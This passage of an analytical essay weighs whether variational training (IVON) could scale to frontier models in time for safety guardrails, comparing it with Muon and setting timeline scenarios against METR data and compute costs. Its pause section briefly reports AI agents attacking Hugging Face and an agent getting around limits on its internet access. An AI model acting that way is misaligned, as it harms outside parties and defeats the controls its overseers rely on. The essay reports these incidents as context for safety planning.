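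The experiments from August 2026 are a partial exception. Before the reinforcement learning, the researchers used IVON to fine-tune both models for two passes over about 2 million examples. The examples could be up to 4,096 tokens long, and if they averaged more than about 1,400, this stage took more computation per model than the 773-million-weight GPT-2 run. IVON can evidently train about nine times as many weights at once as the pretraining record suggests.

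But those models could already write fluent text when training switched to IVON. The posterior also hardly developed during this stage, and starting the reinforcement learning from its curvature values worked no better than starting from a constant. The researchers think learning the posterior during pretraining might help, but they didn't have the compute to try it.

### The case that small runs understate IVON

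Khan argues that IVON is similar enough to Adam to be usable for modern language models, and Shen and colleagues call it a drop-in replacement. If that holds at scale, a laboratory could switch to IVON for its next model without the intermediate steps that a new type of network might need. The published runs would then be small because of academic budgets, not because of a limit of the method.

There are some reasons to expect IVON to do well in larger runs. Shen and colleagues observed that longer training and larger batches seem to help it more than they help SGD, possibly because both improve the curvature estimate. When training is spread over many chips, each chip can also draw its own random weights, which makes the average over the chips less noisy without requiring any chip to compute an extra gradient.

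The overhead may also be smaller than the GPT-2 runs suggest. In the reinforcement-learning experiments, a step took 2.72 minutes with AdamW and 2.76 minutes with IVON, or 1.5% longer, when IVON drew one set of weights per step. However, generating solutions takes up much of each step, so the choice of optimizer has less effect on the total time.

Large runs could also create communication problems. If every chip draws its own noise, the chips have to combine their curvature estimates as well as their gradients, so they exchange two numbers per weight instead of one. This hardly matters on eight chips in one machine, but communication can be a bottleneck on thousands of chips, and engineers might have to share noise between them and lose some of the benefit of drawing it separately.

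IVON's settings also vary a lot between tasks. The learning rate was between 0.15 and 0.3 for GPT-2, 50 for fine-tuning the 7-billion-weight models and 1 for training them with reinforcement learning. The best effective sample size, λ, differed tenfold between the two models. A laboratory can't easily search for settings on a run it can afford only once. It would need a reliable way to predict them from smaller runs, and nobody seems to have published one for IVON.

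### Why a laboratory would hesitate

Taking 20% longer to train is a serious drawback for an optimizer at the frontier. On a run the size of Grok 4's, AdamW could perform another 10²⁶ operations in the extra time, five times the computation that went into GPT-4. A laboratory could use that time to train a larger model or train the same one for longer, and it could predict the improvement fairly well. IVON's small gain in perplexity could disappear against a better-tuned AdamW.

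A 20% increase in training compute looks smaller as a delay, since frontier runs grow by that much in about six weeks at fivefold growth per year. A developer with a strong reason to want a posterior could accept that delay, but it would also have to want to use the posterior at prediction time. Posterior averaging takes extra compute, which a company with millions of users would notice far more than a slower training run.

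Recent results are not a strong reason to switch to variational training for performance alone. In the reinforcement-learning experiments, the simplest method replaced AdamW with IVON and drew one set of weights per step. It scored 42.7% on mathematics with Olmo 3, against 43.0% for AdamW, and 46.2% with Qwen2.5-Math, against 45.4%. The researchers conclude that this change alone brings no meaningful improvement on average. C3PO showed clearer gains, but each step took longer.

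### How Muon reached very large models

Laboratories can adopt a new optimizer quickly when they expect it to save compute, as they did with Muon. Like Adam, Muon averages gradients over time, but it then adjusts the update for each weight matrix so that all directions have roughly equal strength. An update with a strength of 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another is changed to about 1 in both, so the weaker direction also gets trained.

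Jordan and colleagues introduced Muon in 2024. In February 2025, Jingyuan Liu and colleagues reported using it to train Moonlight on 5.7 trillion tokens. Moonlight has 16 billion weights and uses 3 billion of them per token, so by the same rule as before, training took about 10²³ operations, 450 times as many as the largest IVON pretraining run. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists Zhipu AI's GLM-4.5 and GLM-5 and the 2026 model DeepSeek-V4 as later models trained with Muon. Muon was therefore being used to train some of the largest open models about two years after its introduction.

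According to *MuonAll* (2025), Liu and colleagues had to add weight decay and adjust the size of the updates before Muon worked well at scale. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) describes further versions from 2025, including MuonClip, which makes training more stable, and another that reduces communication between chips. IVON would probably need similar work, and its developers can't know what to fix until somebody tries a large run.

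*Muon* (2025) reports that the Muon optimizer reaches a given loss with 48–52% of the computation AdamW needs. The optimizer also scales its updates to match the size of AdamW's, so users can keep many of their AdamW settings. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) adds that Muon stores one running average per weight instead of Adam's two. By contrast, IVON took more time and memory than AdamW on GPT-2, and it needs its own settings.

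Muon's advantage may be smaller than its supporters claim. Wen and colleagues found that it shrank on larger models once they had tuned AdamW properly. In October 2026, *When Does Muon Actually Win?* compared the two optimizers on a small set of language tasks and a small set of image tasks. Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 paired comparisons at equal data, but AdamW did better on language at equal training time because Muon's own calculations took up more than half of its training time. A badly chosen setting also hurt Muon's results more than AdamW's.

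Laboratories adopted it anyway, perhaps because the amount of calculation it requires depends on the number of weights, not the number of tokens in a batch, and so takes a smaller share of the time when batches are large. The same should be true of drawing IVON's random weights.

Some developers need little evidence of their own before they switch optimizers. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), which presents a family of Portuguese language models, compared AdamW with a combination of AdamW and Muon on about 25 billion tokens. Its developers chose the combination for the full training run because it kept the size of the gradients much steadier. IVON's developers have published runs twice as long. But the Tucano developers could also point to other groups that had already used Muon on large models, and IVON has no such example yet.

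A laboratory might adopt IVON for safety even if it slowed training. A 20% overhead would add 18 days to a 90-day run, and OpenAI accepted a delay of about that length for safety reasons in 2026. However, OpenAI was addressing an immediate hazard, and no published experiment shows that IVON makes a large model less dangerous.

### How fast agents are improving

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures their progress by the length of the tasks they can complete. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) reports a 50% time horizon of 214 minutes for GPT-5. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) reports at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

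These figures are much less certain than they look. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because its current test has too few tasks that long. In March 2026, it corrected an earlier analysis that had overstated recent models' horizons by up to a quarter. METR also seems not to have published a horizon for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship. The tests measure how long a task a model can handle, not whether it would do harm if left to work alone for that long.

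The growth rate of the time horizon is uncertain too. METR found a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, but about 196 days since 2019. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of the AI Futures Project estimated 4 to 4.5 months in their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026). A time horizon of 16 hours in March 2026 would reach 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work, after seven doublings. That would be in late 2027 at METR's faster rate, in the second half of 2028 at the AI Futures rate, and around the end of 2029 at METR's slower rate.

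Agents can be dangerous before they reach a time horizon of a year. In February 2026, OpenAI treated a model as "High" in cyber capability for the first time, as a precaution. In July, a large group of its agents probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). On 1 September, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at "Critical", the highest level in its safety framework (*Path to Astra*, September 2026). Bayesian pretraining is therefore too late to precede the danger from hacking, but it could still be ready before agents become dangerous in more ways or much harder to stop.

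### What the pauses of 2026 bought

The attack led to the first of several pauses. OpenAI stopped part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, as it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). In September, OpenAI announced a broader pause for its most capable models after an agent got around limits on its internet access (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, September 2026).

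These pauses show that laboratories will sometimes slow down, but they're far too short to narrow the gap much. At fivefold growth per year, computation grows by about 6% in two weeks, while the gap between IVON and Grok 4 is a factor of 2.2 million. The broader pause from September could last longer, since OpenAI says it will resume only when it is confident in additional safeguards. The pause would help Bayesian research only if somebody used the time to run larger Bayesian experiments.

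### If there is a year and a half

The fast case assumes that OpenAI meets its own goal. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the company says it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, 17 months from October 2026. METR's faster trend points to a similar date. If AI systems then speed up AI research, safety methods may have to be in use before that date to have much effect.

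This is probably too little time for Bayesian pretraining. Muon took about two years to reach very large models, even though it was expected to halve the computation needed for training. IVON would have to get there faster, with less incentive for developers to adopt it. LawZero also plans to train its final Predictor from scratch, using methods it hasn't finished designing.

Bayesian fine-tuning could arrive in time, since anyone with access to a model's weights can add an adapter in days. It would have to improve a guardrail's estimates of harm from unfamiliar actions more than temperature scaling does, and that improvement would have to persist when a capable agent searches for the guardrail's mistakes. Researchers could test both in 2027 on existing models.

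Access to model weights is a more awkward problem. Researchers outside the leading laboratories can fit adapters only to open-weight models, which are usually less capable than the best closed ones. If a guardrail has to be as capable as the agent it checks, OpenAI or Anthropic would have to build a Bayesian guardrail for its own strongest models, or give others access to the weights.

### If there are three to six years

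A middle case runs from the end of 2029, based on METR's slower trend, to October 2032, when forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected the first general AI system (Metaculus list of AGI questions, July 2026). That would leave enough time to test variational pretraining in stages.

Money would not prevent the first stages. The 773-million-weight GPT-2 run took up to 576 chip-hours. If computation scales in proportion and a chip-hour costs $2, which is only a rough assumption, runs of different sizes would cost:

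| Size of run | Operations | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest IVON pretraining run | 2.3 × 10²⁰ | 576 | about $1,200 |
| Moonlight | 10²³ | 260,000 | about $500,000 |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 50 million | about $100 million |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 1.3 billion | about $2.5 billion |

These estimates assume the type of chip Shen's team used, and newer chips do more computation for the same money. They leave out salaries, failed runs and the search for good settings. Still, LawZero could easily afford a run the size of Moonlight's from the funding Canada and Germany have announced. A run the size of GPT-4's might take close to half of that funding.

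The sensible first step is an independent comparison of IVON with a well-tuned AdamW at GPT-2 scale. If IVON still looks competitive, the next step is a run the size of Moonlight, which would show whether training stays stable, whether settings carry over from smaller models, and whether the posterior contains useful information that a standard model lacks. A clear success in 2027 or 2028 would leave time for a laboratory to use the method in a frontier model before the end of this period.

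A small organization wouldn't have time to catch up alone. Three more years of fivefold annual growth would make frontier runs 125 times larger, and six years would make them about 16,000 times larger. Growth may well slow before then, because such runs would become enormously expensive. But even a run at today's frontier would cost several times LawZero's announced funding. A large company or several governments would therefore have to pay for a frontier-scale Predictor, and they would first want to see that the smaller version works.

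### If there are more than twenty years

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts and people with strong forecasting records. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a median date for artificial general intelligence of 2050 among the experts and 2047 among the forecasters, assuming it arrives before 2100. The survey uses a demanding standard, under which AI must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

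If dangerous agents are more than twenty years away, the size of today's runs would hardly matter, because researchers could try many designs and a university might be able to afford hardware that now fills a data centre. However, researchers first proposed variational learning for neural networks in 1993, and 33 years later the largest published pretraining run that uses it still has fewer than a billion weights. More time would help only if Bayesian pretraining also offered something developers wanted enough to pay for.

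There are also good reasons not to plan around this case. The institute itself says in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The survey question is about a system better than most professionals at nearly everything, whereas OpenAI's framework classes a model as Critical for its hacking ability alone. Even if the experts are right about 2050, guardrails for today's agents will have to use methods that work on current models.
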